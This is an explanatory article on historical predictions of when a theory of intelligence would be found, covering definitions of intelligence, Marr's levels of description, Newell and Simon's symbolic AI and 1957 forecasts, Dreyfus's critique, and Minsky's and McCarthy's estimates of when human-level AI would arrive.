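# Forecasts of When a Theory of Intelligence Will Be Found, and How They Have Fared

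## What a theory of intelligence would be, and what it means to predict one

A theory of intelligence is a general account of what intelligence is and how it works, which people could use to explain, predict or design intelligent behaviour. Researchers have expected such a theory since the 1950s, and some have predicted when it would arrive. No candidate has won general agreement. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton said that "the researchers will figure it out eventually." He said this as one step in an argument that AI, or people augmented by it, will one day succeed humanity.

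Remarks of this kind can carry three separate claims: that somebody will find a theory, when they will find it, and which theory it will be. Sutton's sentence commits him only to the first. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides for a talk, he argues that if people are biological machines, we will eventually reverse engineer them. That may well be right, but the same argument could have been made in 1850, so it doesn't tell us when a theory will be found, and it doesn't favour any particular candidate. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, separated the claims more carefully in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He expected research to succeed in the end. He also reported that most of his colleagues thought the field needed new fundamental ideas, and he concluded that nobody could predict the date of human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of intellectual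 work people do.

Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to gain as much reward as possible over time. Most current AI is based on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. A network learns the strengths of these connections, called weights, from data rather than having a programmer set them. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of these units. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network trained first to predict text and then to be useful.

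### Definitions of intelligence

Psychologists and AI researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls a 1986 survey in which two dozen prominent psychologists all gave somewhat different answers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions and found that many seemed to mean the same thing in different words. Most of these definitions treat intelligence as a property of an agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. They relate intelligence to how well the agent succeeds and how well it adapts when the goal or the surroundings change. Legg and Hutter summarized this as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a formula.

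McCarthy's definition of intelligence, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", is close to theirs. The word "computational" excludes physical strength, which also helps people achieve goals but which nobody counts as intelligence. McCarthy answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition that doesn't refer to human beings. His reason was that nobody could characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

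Sutton has adopted McCarthy's wording, but much of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a goal, and whether a thermostat, for example, has one. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, which summarises a note Sutton wrote in 2016, Sutton borrows his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. On that view, whether a system has a goal depends partly on who is observing it. In the interview, Patel suggested that LLMs do have a goal, which is to predict the next piece of text. Sutton refused to call that a goal, because predicting text does not change anything in the world. So two people could accept McCarthy's definition and still disagree about whether an LLM is intelligent at all.

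Chollet argues that skill at chess is good evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, who must have learned the game, but not in a machine, whose builders can program the skill in or produce it with unlimited training data. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He built a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this, and he says explicitly that his definition is meant to be useful, not the one true definition.

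Each approach can go wrong in its own way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to settle claims about general AI, points out that performance definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. A test based on Chollet's definition runs the opposite risk of measuring a knack for one class of puzzle. The choice of definition also determines what a forecaster is predicting. A theory built on McCarthy's definition has to account for whatever computation a chess program performs to win. Chollet would regard the finished program as a product of intelligence and would want a theory of the process that made it. The two could therefore disagree about whether the same piece of science was nearly complete or barely begun.

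### Marr's three levels

A definition of intelligence describes what to look for but doesn't explain how anything manages to do it. The usual vocabulary for that question comes from David Marr, a vision scientist who moved from brain research to MIT's AI laboratory in the 1970s. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) used four levels of description. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) reduced them to three and explained them using a supermarket cash register as an example.

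At the top level, Marr explains what the register computes and why. It adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them, and he derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, so $a + 0 = a$. The order of the goods doesn't change the total, so $a + b = b + a$. Neither does splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately, so $(a + b) + c = a + (b + c)$. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price, so $a + (-a) = 0$. Marr argues that these conditions make addition the right operation, whatever the machine looks like inside.

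The middle level is the procedure and a way of writing the numbers. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary, or as XXXVII in Roman numerals. With ordinary numerals, one can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9, but that procedure doesn't work with Roman numerals. The bottom level is the physical material that carries out the procedure. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register, but the child uses a brain and the register uses wires and transistors.

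A person can understand one of these levels thoroughly without understanding another. The shopper understands the register at the top level well enough to spot a wrong total, without knowing whether it works in tens or in twos. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examined the reverse case, using the chip from an early video game console. Engineers had already mapped all 3,510 of its transistors and every connection between them. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and then studied it as neuroscientists study brains. One method was to remove transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases the removal had no effect on the games, and in 1,560 all three games failed. Some of the remaining removals stopped only one game, even though no transistor is specific to one game. The transistors do simple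 jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that any program may use. Jonas and Kording had complete data at the bottom level, but the standard methods did not lead them to the organisation of the chip that electrical engineering students learn.

Marr thought the top level of explanation mattered most. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because without aerodynamics nobody can see why feathers have the shape they do. The levels are only loosely connected, so a forecast that scientists will "understand the brain" could come true if they mapped its wiring but still didn't know what the wiring is for.

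### Understanding intelligence and building it

McCarthy used chess to illustrate the difference between making a thing work and knowing how it works. Researchers used to call chess the fruit fly of AI, because geneticists had worked out inheritance by studying fruit flies. But people who built chess programs mostly wanted to win, and McCarthy complained that it was as if the geneticists of 1910 had held fruit fly races and concentrated on breeding winners. They would have bred faster flies without needing to know what a gene was. Sutton similarly observes that parents produce new intelligent beings all the time without understanding how intelligence works.

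Neural networks have made the comparison sharper. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into one: an architecture (the layout of the units), a set of data, a measure of error, and a rule for changing the weights. The rule can be as short as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step. In words: find the direction in which the error falls fastest, move every weight a little that way, and repeat. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines. What comes out of training is millions of weights, all open to inspection, and Lillicrap and Kording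 knew of nobody who felt they grasped how the result tells a cat from a dog.

Seven years on, Simon and colleagues still find no unified scientific framework that explains why or how such networks succeed. Interpretability, the research into what a trained network computes internally, has produced many findings, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field with little agreement on an overall framework. Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, reports on a commentary in *Nature* whose four authors argue that some existing systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. That claim is compatible with the lack of a theory, because it is about ability, and a machine's ability can far exceed anyone's understanding of it.

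### The parts of a forecast

A checkable forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is the observable condition that settles whether the forecast came true. A forecast that something will happen "eventually" has no date, so the passing of time can never prove it wrong. The probability matters because someone who gives an event a one-in-four chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it doesn't happen.

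Sutton's slides contain most of the parts of a forecast. He gives a 25% chance by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040, that people will understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as themselves. But the slides include no resolution criterion, and the event combines understanding with building. If machines match people at everything by 2040 but nobody can say why they work, the event will not have happened on a strict reading of Sutton's words, though many people would say it had.

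Criteria for ability are easier to write than criteria for understanding, because ability can be tested with an exam. Jonas and Kording discuss two possible criteria for understanding a system, the ability to repair it when it breaks and the ability to describe one part so exactly that a synthetic replacement would do its job. For neural networks, a criterion might be that by the end of 2035, a team that knows only a network's architecture, data and learning rule will predict its scores on twenty new tests to within five points, before anyone trains it. This is specific enough to settle a bet, though it is narrow, and a critic could fairly object that prediction is not yet explanation.

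### Four tests for a finished theory

Simon and colleagues list seven requirements for the theory of deep learning they hope for, which they call learning mechanics: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble about its limits. For a theory of intelligence in general, four tests cover most of what people have wanted. It should explain, predict, guide design, and cover both brains and machines. These tests apply to each forecast from the 1950s to the present.

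An explanation must be shorter than what it explains. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short recipe for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that human abilities are even harder to compress, because so much of what people know (that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns carry them) comes from a world that has no short description. If so, a theory could explain how a system learns without ever giving a compact account of what it has learned. Marr was more hopeful, because physicists can describe a bottle of gas by its temperature and pressure without following each particle. Lillicrap and Kording reply that gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.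 Simon and colleagues think the physicists' approach can work for neural networks, at least for coarse averages over a network. This disagreement bears directly on whether the forecasts can come true.

At a minimum, a theory of intelligence should let us predict, without running a program, whether it can handle a new case. Marr complained that in the AI of his day, running the program was often the only way to find out. A theory should also guide design, which Marr's own early work failed to do. In 1969 he proposed that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is a memory for learning motor skills. Evidence for this gradually accumulated, but the theory disappointed him because, even if true, it did not show him how to program a mechanical arm.

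The last test is the most demanding and perhaps the most open to dispute. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) requires a definition to apply uniformly to humans, machines and natural systems, much as one account of addition covers both the child and the cash register. But Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate methods even for measuring it. If she is right, brains and machines may share a theory only at Marr's top level, and each would need its own account of procedure and hardware. A complete theory of deep learning would then be a large achievement, but it would not explain the brain's procedures.

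## Simon and Newell: intelligence as symbol search, expected within ten years

In August 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College, studying what they called artificial intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Such a description would be a large part of a theory of intelligence, so the conjecture amounts to saying that a theory is possible, though it doesn't say when one will be found. For the summer, they hoped only for "a significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They suspected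 that the computers of the day were too slow and had too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were about to start work on such a program. Simon (not the Simon of the 2026 paper on learning mechanics) was a social scientist who studied how managers make decisions. Newell had trained in physics and worked for the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica. They met through a study of Air Force radar crews, and both came to see people as processors of information. According to Simon's memoir of his friend, *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell decided to study the mind by simulating it when he heard a talk in September 1954 about a working program that learned to recognise letters.

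### The Logic Theorist

Their first program, written with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw, looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Before they ran it on a computer, they had people act it out. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each played one subroutine. *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007) dates the end of this hand simulation to December 1955. A computer printed the first proof in August 1956.

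The Logic Theorist works backwards from the statement it has to prove towards the axioms and any theorems it has already proved. One of its rules is substitution. Given the axiom "(p or p) implies p", it can replace every p with "p or q", which gives "((p or q) or (p or q)) implies (p or q)". Many such rewritings are possible at each step, and each leads to many more, so the number of possibilities is hundreds or thousands of digits long. To avoid trying them all, the program uses heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps but can't guarantee success. For the harder proofs it typically searches about 50 branches.

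Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, gave the program the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each, and took up to 45 minutes on the slowest. The order of the problems mattered a great deal. The program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory. It failed when the researchers reset its memory to the axioms, but succeeded after fifteen minutes when they restored a single earlier theorem as a hint.

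People also do better with hints and with easier problems first, and Newell and colleagues took this as evidence that the program resembled a human problem solver. They also made the larger claim that explaining a piece of behaviour in psychology should mean writing a program of simple, fully specified operations that produces it. They regarded such a program as a theory in the same sense that a differential equation is a theory of an electrical circuit. Many psychologists had treated insight as close to magic, but their program found proofs by following a list of instructions.

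The argument is weakest where it moves from "this program can do it" to "people do it this way". Newell and colleagues knew this objection and replied that the only rival mechanism anyone had fully specified was exhaustive search, which would need hundreds or even thousands of years for proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. But the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics, as Dreyfus (1965) noted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Heuristic search was therefore one sufficient method among several. Simon later answered that critics who called the Logic Theorist primitive had misunderstood its purpose, because he wanted to study the mind and not to prove theorems quickly. That answer is fair, but it means the evidence has to come from people.

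### Means-ends analysis and the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon collected evidence from people by asking them to think aloud while they solved logic problems. In the summer of 1957, they derived a procedure, which they called means-ends analysis, from one person's transcript. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, recalls an action that usually reduces that kind of difference, and applies it. If the action isn't possible yet, the solver sets a smaller goal of making it possible.

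A puzzle with two discs shows how this works. There are three pegs in a row, and a small disc sits on top of a large one on the left peg. The goal is to move both discs to the right peg, one at a time, without ever putting the large disc on the small one.

1. Compare the start with the goal. Both discs are on the wrong peg. Take the large one first, because it is harder to move.
2. Look for an action that removes this difference. Moving the large disc to the right peg would do it, but the small disc is in the way.
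3. Set a subgoal: get the small disc off the large one while keeping the right peg free. Moving it to the middle peg does this.
4. Return to the action that had to wait, and move the large disc to the right peg.
5. Compare again. The small disc is on the middle peg and should be on the right one. Move it there. No differences remain.

The General Problem Solver (GPS), described in Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), ran this cycle on any problem that someone had put into a suitable form. That person had to supply the possible situations, the possible actions and a guide to which actions reduce which differences, although the researchers also found ways for GPS to learn some of this. In the disc puzzle, this guide includes "take the large one first", which contributes much to the solution.

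GPS also solved the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. In the usual version, three of each have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Nobody can solve it by reducing the difference at every crossing, because at one point two people have to row back to the side they came from. Simon says that means-ends analysis does not guarantee success in general. He also recalls that GPS tended to go deeper and deeper into subgoals, with no way for the top level of the program to regain control.

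Even so, GPS separated a general method from the particular subject, as one would want a theory of intelligence to do. By 1970 the theory also included numbers. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell described a mind that does one thing at a time, in steps of tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Its short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and its long-term memory has no practical limit but takes five or ten seconds to store a new symbol. Simon and Newell argued that these few limits, together with the structure of the task, largely determine how a person can solve a problem. They also admitted that the claim that the Logic Theorist matched human processes, and not just human results, had rested on "slender evidence".

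The idea that people think serially, doing one thing at a time, has a slightly suspicious history. Simon once wrote that since computers are serial devices, it was natural to suppose that people are serial too. Gigerenzer and Goldstein regard this as an example of one way scientists arrive at new theories, which is to model what they study on a tool they use every day. A theory with that origin may still be true, but its plausibility to people who work with computers isn't enough to support it.

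### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon generalised their work into a hypothesis about every possible mind: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is, roughly, a physical thing that stores patterns and can read, write, compare and erase them, as a digital computer does.

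Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* reproduces Simon and Newell's definitions of "necessary" and "sufficient". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against this hypothesis. LLMs run on digital computers, which are physical symbol systems, so their success can't refute the claim that such systems are sufficient for intelligence. But it would be strange to call LLMs a triumph for Newell and Simon, because nobody wrote the heuristics into them. The claim that symbol systems are necessary depends on what counts as a symbol. If any stored pattern counts, the brain qualifies and the claim is nearly empty. If symbols must be discrete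 items like the p and q of the Logic Theorist, the claim is substantial, but neural networks are hard to reconcile with it. Under either definition, someone who accepted the hypothesis would still not know which program to write, so it does badly on the test of guiding design.

### The predictions of November 1957

The famous dates come from a talk Simon gave at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. He and Newell published it jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Operations research applies mathematics to management problems, and Simon said it had so far dealt mainly with well-structured ones, where somebody can put the goal into numbers and a known procedure finds the answer. Most executive decisions aren't like that. But Simon said researchers now had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve the other kind of problem,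 in a passage reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist. He warned that successful programs were still very few.

Simon thought the beginnings of a theory of intelligence already existed, so his predictions were about what would follow from it, not whether someone would find one. He said that by November 1967 a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Computers would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

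In a letter to the editor about "Heuristic Problem Solving", the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully stating what the words meant. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they use those words of human beings. Bellman also jokingly offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. The joke has some truth in it, because a single success can refute the prediction that machines will never play good chess, but no single failure can refute the prediction that they soon will.

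The chess prediction had failed badly by its 1967 deadline. In October 1960, the program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Programs improved over the next two years, but none came close to the world title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

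The way Deep Blue won matters more here than the delay. According to an account quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), the first AI researchers believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have got to the core of human intellect. Simon therefore planned to find out which heuristics expert players use and give them to the computer. IBM's engineers instead relied on fast calculation, and one of them said that Deep Blue was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". AlphaZero, which Google built in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing millions of games against itself. Chess programs now beat every human player, and their success did not depend on a theory of how people think.

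The theorem prediction had also not come true by its deadline. The best-known candidate was a proof by Herbert Gelernter's geometry program that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One authority in the field declared that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed this proof, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had given it around the year 300. The prediction came true in 2026, about half a century late, when AI systems proved important theorems that mathematicians had long been trying to prove.

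The music prediction is harder to judge, because Simon didn't specify which critics or how many. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, in a style based on Palestrina's counterpoint, and Simon reported that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. One judge's interest falls some way short of critics generally finding "considerable aesthetic value", so the prediction is best counted as a miss for the period to 1967. Today's programs compose in almost any style on request, so the ability Simon had in mind has probably arrived. But he made critics' opinion the test, and there is still no generally accepted verdict from them.

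### Whether psychology turned into computer programs

The fourth prediction is the only one about a theory of the mind. Simon expected that by 1967 most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about programs. This was ambitious because social scientists had done little modelling before 1950. SSRC's *Simulating Cognition* describes a sample of more than 1,200 articles published before that year in leading journals of psychology, economics and three neighbouring fields. Perhaps 12 of them contained anything that a social scientist of the 1960s would have called modelling.

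Psychologists did not take up computer simulation that quickly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have been one of the places most open to the new approach, was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. This was partly because its computer needed so much upkeep. In an average week of 1965–66, debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours the computer was in use. Simon had trouble even in his own department at Carnegie, where younger colleagues felt pushed and stayed as close as they dared to the older behaviourism, which studied what people do and distrusted talk about what goes on in their heads.

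Attitudes changed in the 1970s. In their 1970 review, Simon and Newell wrote that information-processing psychology had joined the mainstream of experimental psychology, "or been joined by" it. Simon later estimated that the number of researchers doing this kind of work at Carnegie had doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. Gigerenzer and Goldstein credit the personal computer with much of the wider change. Once psychologists used computers every day, they argue, it felt natural to think of the mind as a computer. Simon found their account convincing. If they are right, the theory's popularity is little evidence that it is true.

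The first half of the prediction, that most theories would be programs, is still false in 2026. A great deal of psychology, including most work on personality and social influence, states its theories in words or as statistical relationships. The second half is far looser, because it also allows statements about the characteristics of programs. Simon could have counted "People can hold about seven items in short-term memory" as such a statement, though it sounds like ordinary psychology. On that reading he was perhaps half right and a couple of decades late. Simon was more generous to himself when a computer scientist asked him for the source of the chess prediction, in an exchange of emails titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again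 for the same reasons.

The fourth prediction concerns the language in which psychologists would write their theories, so it could have come true in full and on time without psychologists learning how the mind works. Their theories would have been precise, because a program with a vague instruction won't run. That precision is very useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a theory is correct. Simon and Newell conceded as much in 1970, when they wrote that their theories might turn out to be empirically invalid but were at least not magical.

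### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers on AI often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage and finds Simon's meaning less clear. Simon was discussing which jobs people would still hold in 1980. He expected people to keep an advantage over machines in rough and irregular surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services.

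Even in context, Simon's sentence about what machines would be capable of means roughly what it appears to mean, and in 1980 it was false. He was using the economists' idea of comparative advantage, on which people keep the jobs where the machines' lead over them is smallest, even if machines can do every job. The passage therefore shows that he did not expect mass idleness, but it doesn't change his claim about what machines would be able to do. That claim was about ability, not understanding.

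### Dreyfus and the replies to him

In a 1965 paper for RAND, Newell's former employer, Hubert Dreyfus, then a philosopher at MIT, saw the same pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In translation, for example, researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, but ten years and about $16 million of US government money later, there was still no prospect of good automatic translation.

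Dreyfus's explanation was that people have three ways of handling information that digital computers lack. The first is fringe consciousness, a background awareness that lets a chess player sense which part of the board matters without checking every piece. People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, while a program has to use trial and error. And they tolerate ambiguity, so they can follow a sentence in context without first listing everything it might mean. He concluded that whole areas of intelligent behaviour were beyond digital computers and would have to wait for machines "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known prototype. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he went further and argued that expertise rests mainly on unconscious skills that nobody can fully write down as rules.

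The angriest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, defended Simon against the charge of hiding his difficulties, and pointed out that Dreyfus had found many of them in Simon and Newell's own papers. He noted with some pleasure that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while a paper of his was in press. He argued more convincingly that Dreyfus's logic was flawed, because Dreyfus treated a problem as unsolvable when one algorithm failed, and drew conclusions about all digital computers from the weak machines of the 1950s without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity could do. He also thought that the feeling of playing chess is no guide to how a machine has to play it, and a poor guide to how the brain does.

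Sixty years later, Papert has clearly been proved right about computers. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the four areas of stagnation and judged that neural networks outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. The mathematics of 2026 makes that exception hard to defend. These networks run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had ruled out, and the extra capacity he ignored mattered a great deal.

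Dreyfus correctly predicted that the methods of the Logic Theorist and GPS would not extend to translation, recognition and everyday judgment. Machines acquired those abilities when researchers stopped trying to write the rules down and let networks learn from examples. This approach is much closer to Dreyfus's picture of skill than to Simon's, though the networks are not quite the brain-like hardware Dreyfus had in mind. His criticism of Newell and Simon's theory has held up well, but his forecasts of what machines would do were at least as wrong as Simon's. Papert's reply, which measured progress by the performance of machines, did not rescue the theory, because performance has since improved greatly through methods that owe little to heuristic search as Newell and Simon conceived it.

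### Newell's unified theories, and Soar

Newell also had doubts. In his 1973 paper "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win", he complained that psychologists kept framing their questions as pairs of opposites (nature or nurture, serial or parallel, conscious or unconscious), and that the answers did not build on one another and things just got "muddier and muddier". Simon disagreed in print, the only time he did so in their 35 years of collaboration.

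Newell's remedy was to stop making a separate theory for each experiment. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he called for single theories in which one fixed set of mechanisms accounts for memory, learning, problem solving and other parts of cognition. Researchers call a working program of this kind a cognitive architecture. In *The Research of Allen Newell*, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) trace the path from the Logic Theorist and GPS to Soar, Newell's own candidate, which he built with them.

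Soar consists largely of if-then rules, which act whenever their conditions hold. When the rules don't determine what to do next, the program reaches an impasse and sets a subgoal of resolving it. Once it has resolved the impasse, it stores a new rule so that it can act at once next time. This is still recognisably means-ends analysis, but the program now determines when it needs a subgoal and learns from each one. Simon writes that Newell regarded Soar as the next step, not as a final answer. Newell died in 1992, two years after the book came out.

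John Laird and others went on developing Soar for decades after that. Its best-known rival is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson built at Carnegie Mellon and which researchers have used to predict how long people take on particular tasks and what mistakes they make. In 2017, *A Standard Model of the Mind*, by Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, listed features that Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture largely share. This consensus is probably the closest Newell's programme has come to a lasting result, but it is limited to people who build architectures. Psychologists in general have not adopted any of these architectures as their common theory, and the strongest AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks that were not designed from any of them.

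## Minsky and McCarthy: from one generation to five hundred years

Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two of the four people behind the Dartmouth proposal, began as optimists too. At a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He thought it possible but unlikely that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) He also bet that the 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

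Six years later, Minsky (1967) came closer to naming a date in *Computation*, a textbook on the mathematics of computing machines. He wrote that machines could already play games and learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems, and deal with expressions in ordinary language. He then said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

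If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then a machine could beat the world chess champion, but no program could hold an ordinary conversation, so the forecast was clearly wrong. It also concerned making intelligence rather than understanding it. In the preface to the same book, Minsky wrote that computers were unlike anything science had considered before and that people "lack the tools necessary to fully analyze, synthesize, or even think about" them.

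### The quotation in Life magazine

A much shorter forecast is still attributed to Minsky. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest, there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Then it would start to educate itself and reach genius level in a few months.

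Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers at the time. Yet Darrach described following the robot down a corridor. Darrach got the robot's name wrong (it was Shakey) and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could work alone on the moon for months, but a later historian said it could barely manage a straight corridor.

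None of this proves that Minsky's denial was accurate. Muehlhauser didn't find a copy of the rebuttal. In the 1997 interview, Minsky remembered agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so is from 1981. Still, the 1970 Life quotation is disputed and comes from a careless article, so it is poor evidence of what Minsky believed and can't establish a date he predicted. His 1967 sentence is a better basis for judging his forecast.

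Darrach also reported that other AI researchers had commonly given an estimate of 15 years and had all agreed that the machine would come. If so, his sample was very optimistic. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives lower percentages for the same poll, which add up to only 62. These are probably numbers of people, since dividing them by 62 gives shares within about two points of Muehlhauser's. Either way, the largest group expected human-level AI after 2022, so Minsky's confidence in 1967 was never the general opinion of his field. That group's forecast has turned out to be the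 most accurate of the three.

### McCarthy's Einsteins

The laboratory McCarthy founded at Stanford in the 1960s aimed to build a working artificial intelligence system within a decade, according to The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011). But McCarthy's *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence* (1971) described knowledge of both kinds of intelligence as primitive, and noted that people perform many tasks for which nobody had a clear idea of a mechanism. A year later he said human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years.

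The best-known version of McCarthy's forecast dates from 1977. An article that Muehlhauser found quotes him as saying that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs", which he put at 1.7 Einsteins and three-tenths of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. He again gave a range of five to 500 years. Other sources list different ingredients. The New York Times gives 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project, and Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, adds two Maxwells and five Faradays.

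The order of the ingredients is a serious argument, though the decimals are a joke. The Manhattan Project could turn money and engineers into a bomb within a few years because physicists had already discovered nuclear fission. McCarthy thought AI still lacked the equivalent discoveries, and nobody could say how many were missing. If each discovery takes ten years on average, and researchers can't start on one until they have made the one before, the expected wait is ten years for one discovery and two hundred for twenty. More effort might shorten the wait for each discovery, but researchers still couldn't predict a date without knowing how many remain.

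In 2007 McCarthy still held that the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them. If he was right, forecasters can't get a date from the growth of computer power either, though it is the one quantity they could easily extrapolate. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used has only three by individuals published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated computer power to the date when it would match an estimate of the brain's.

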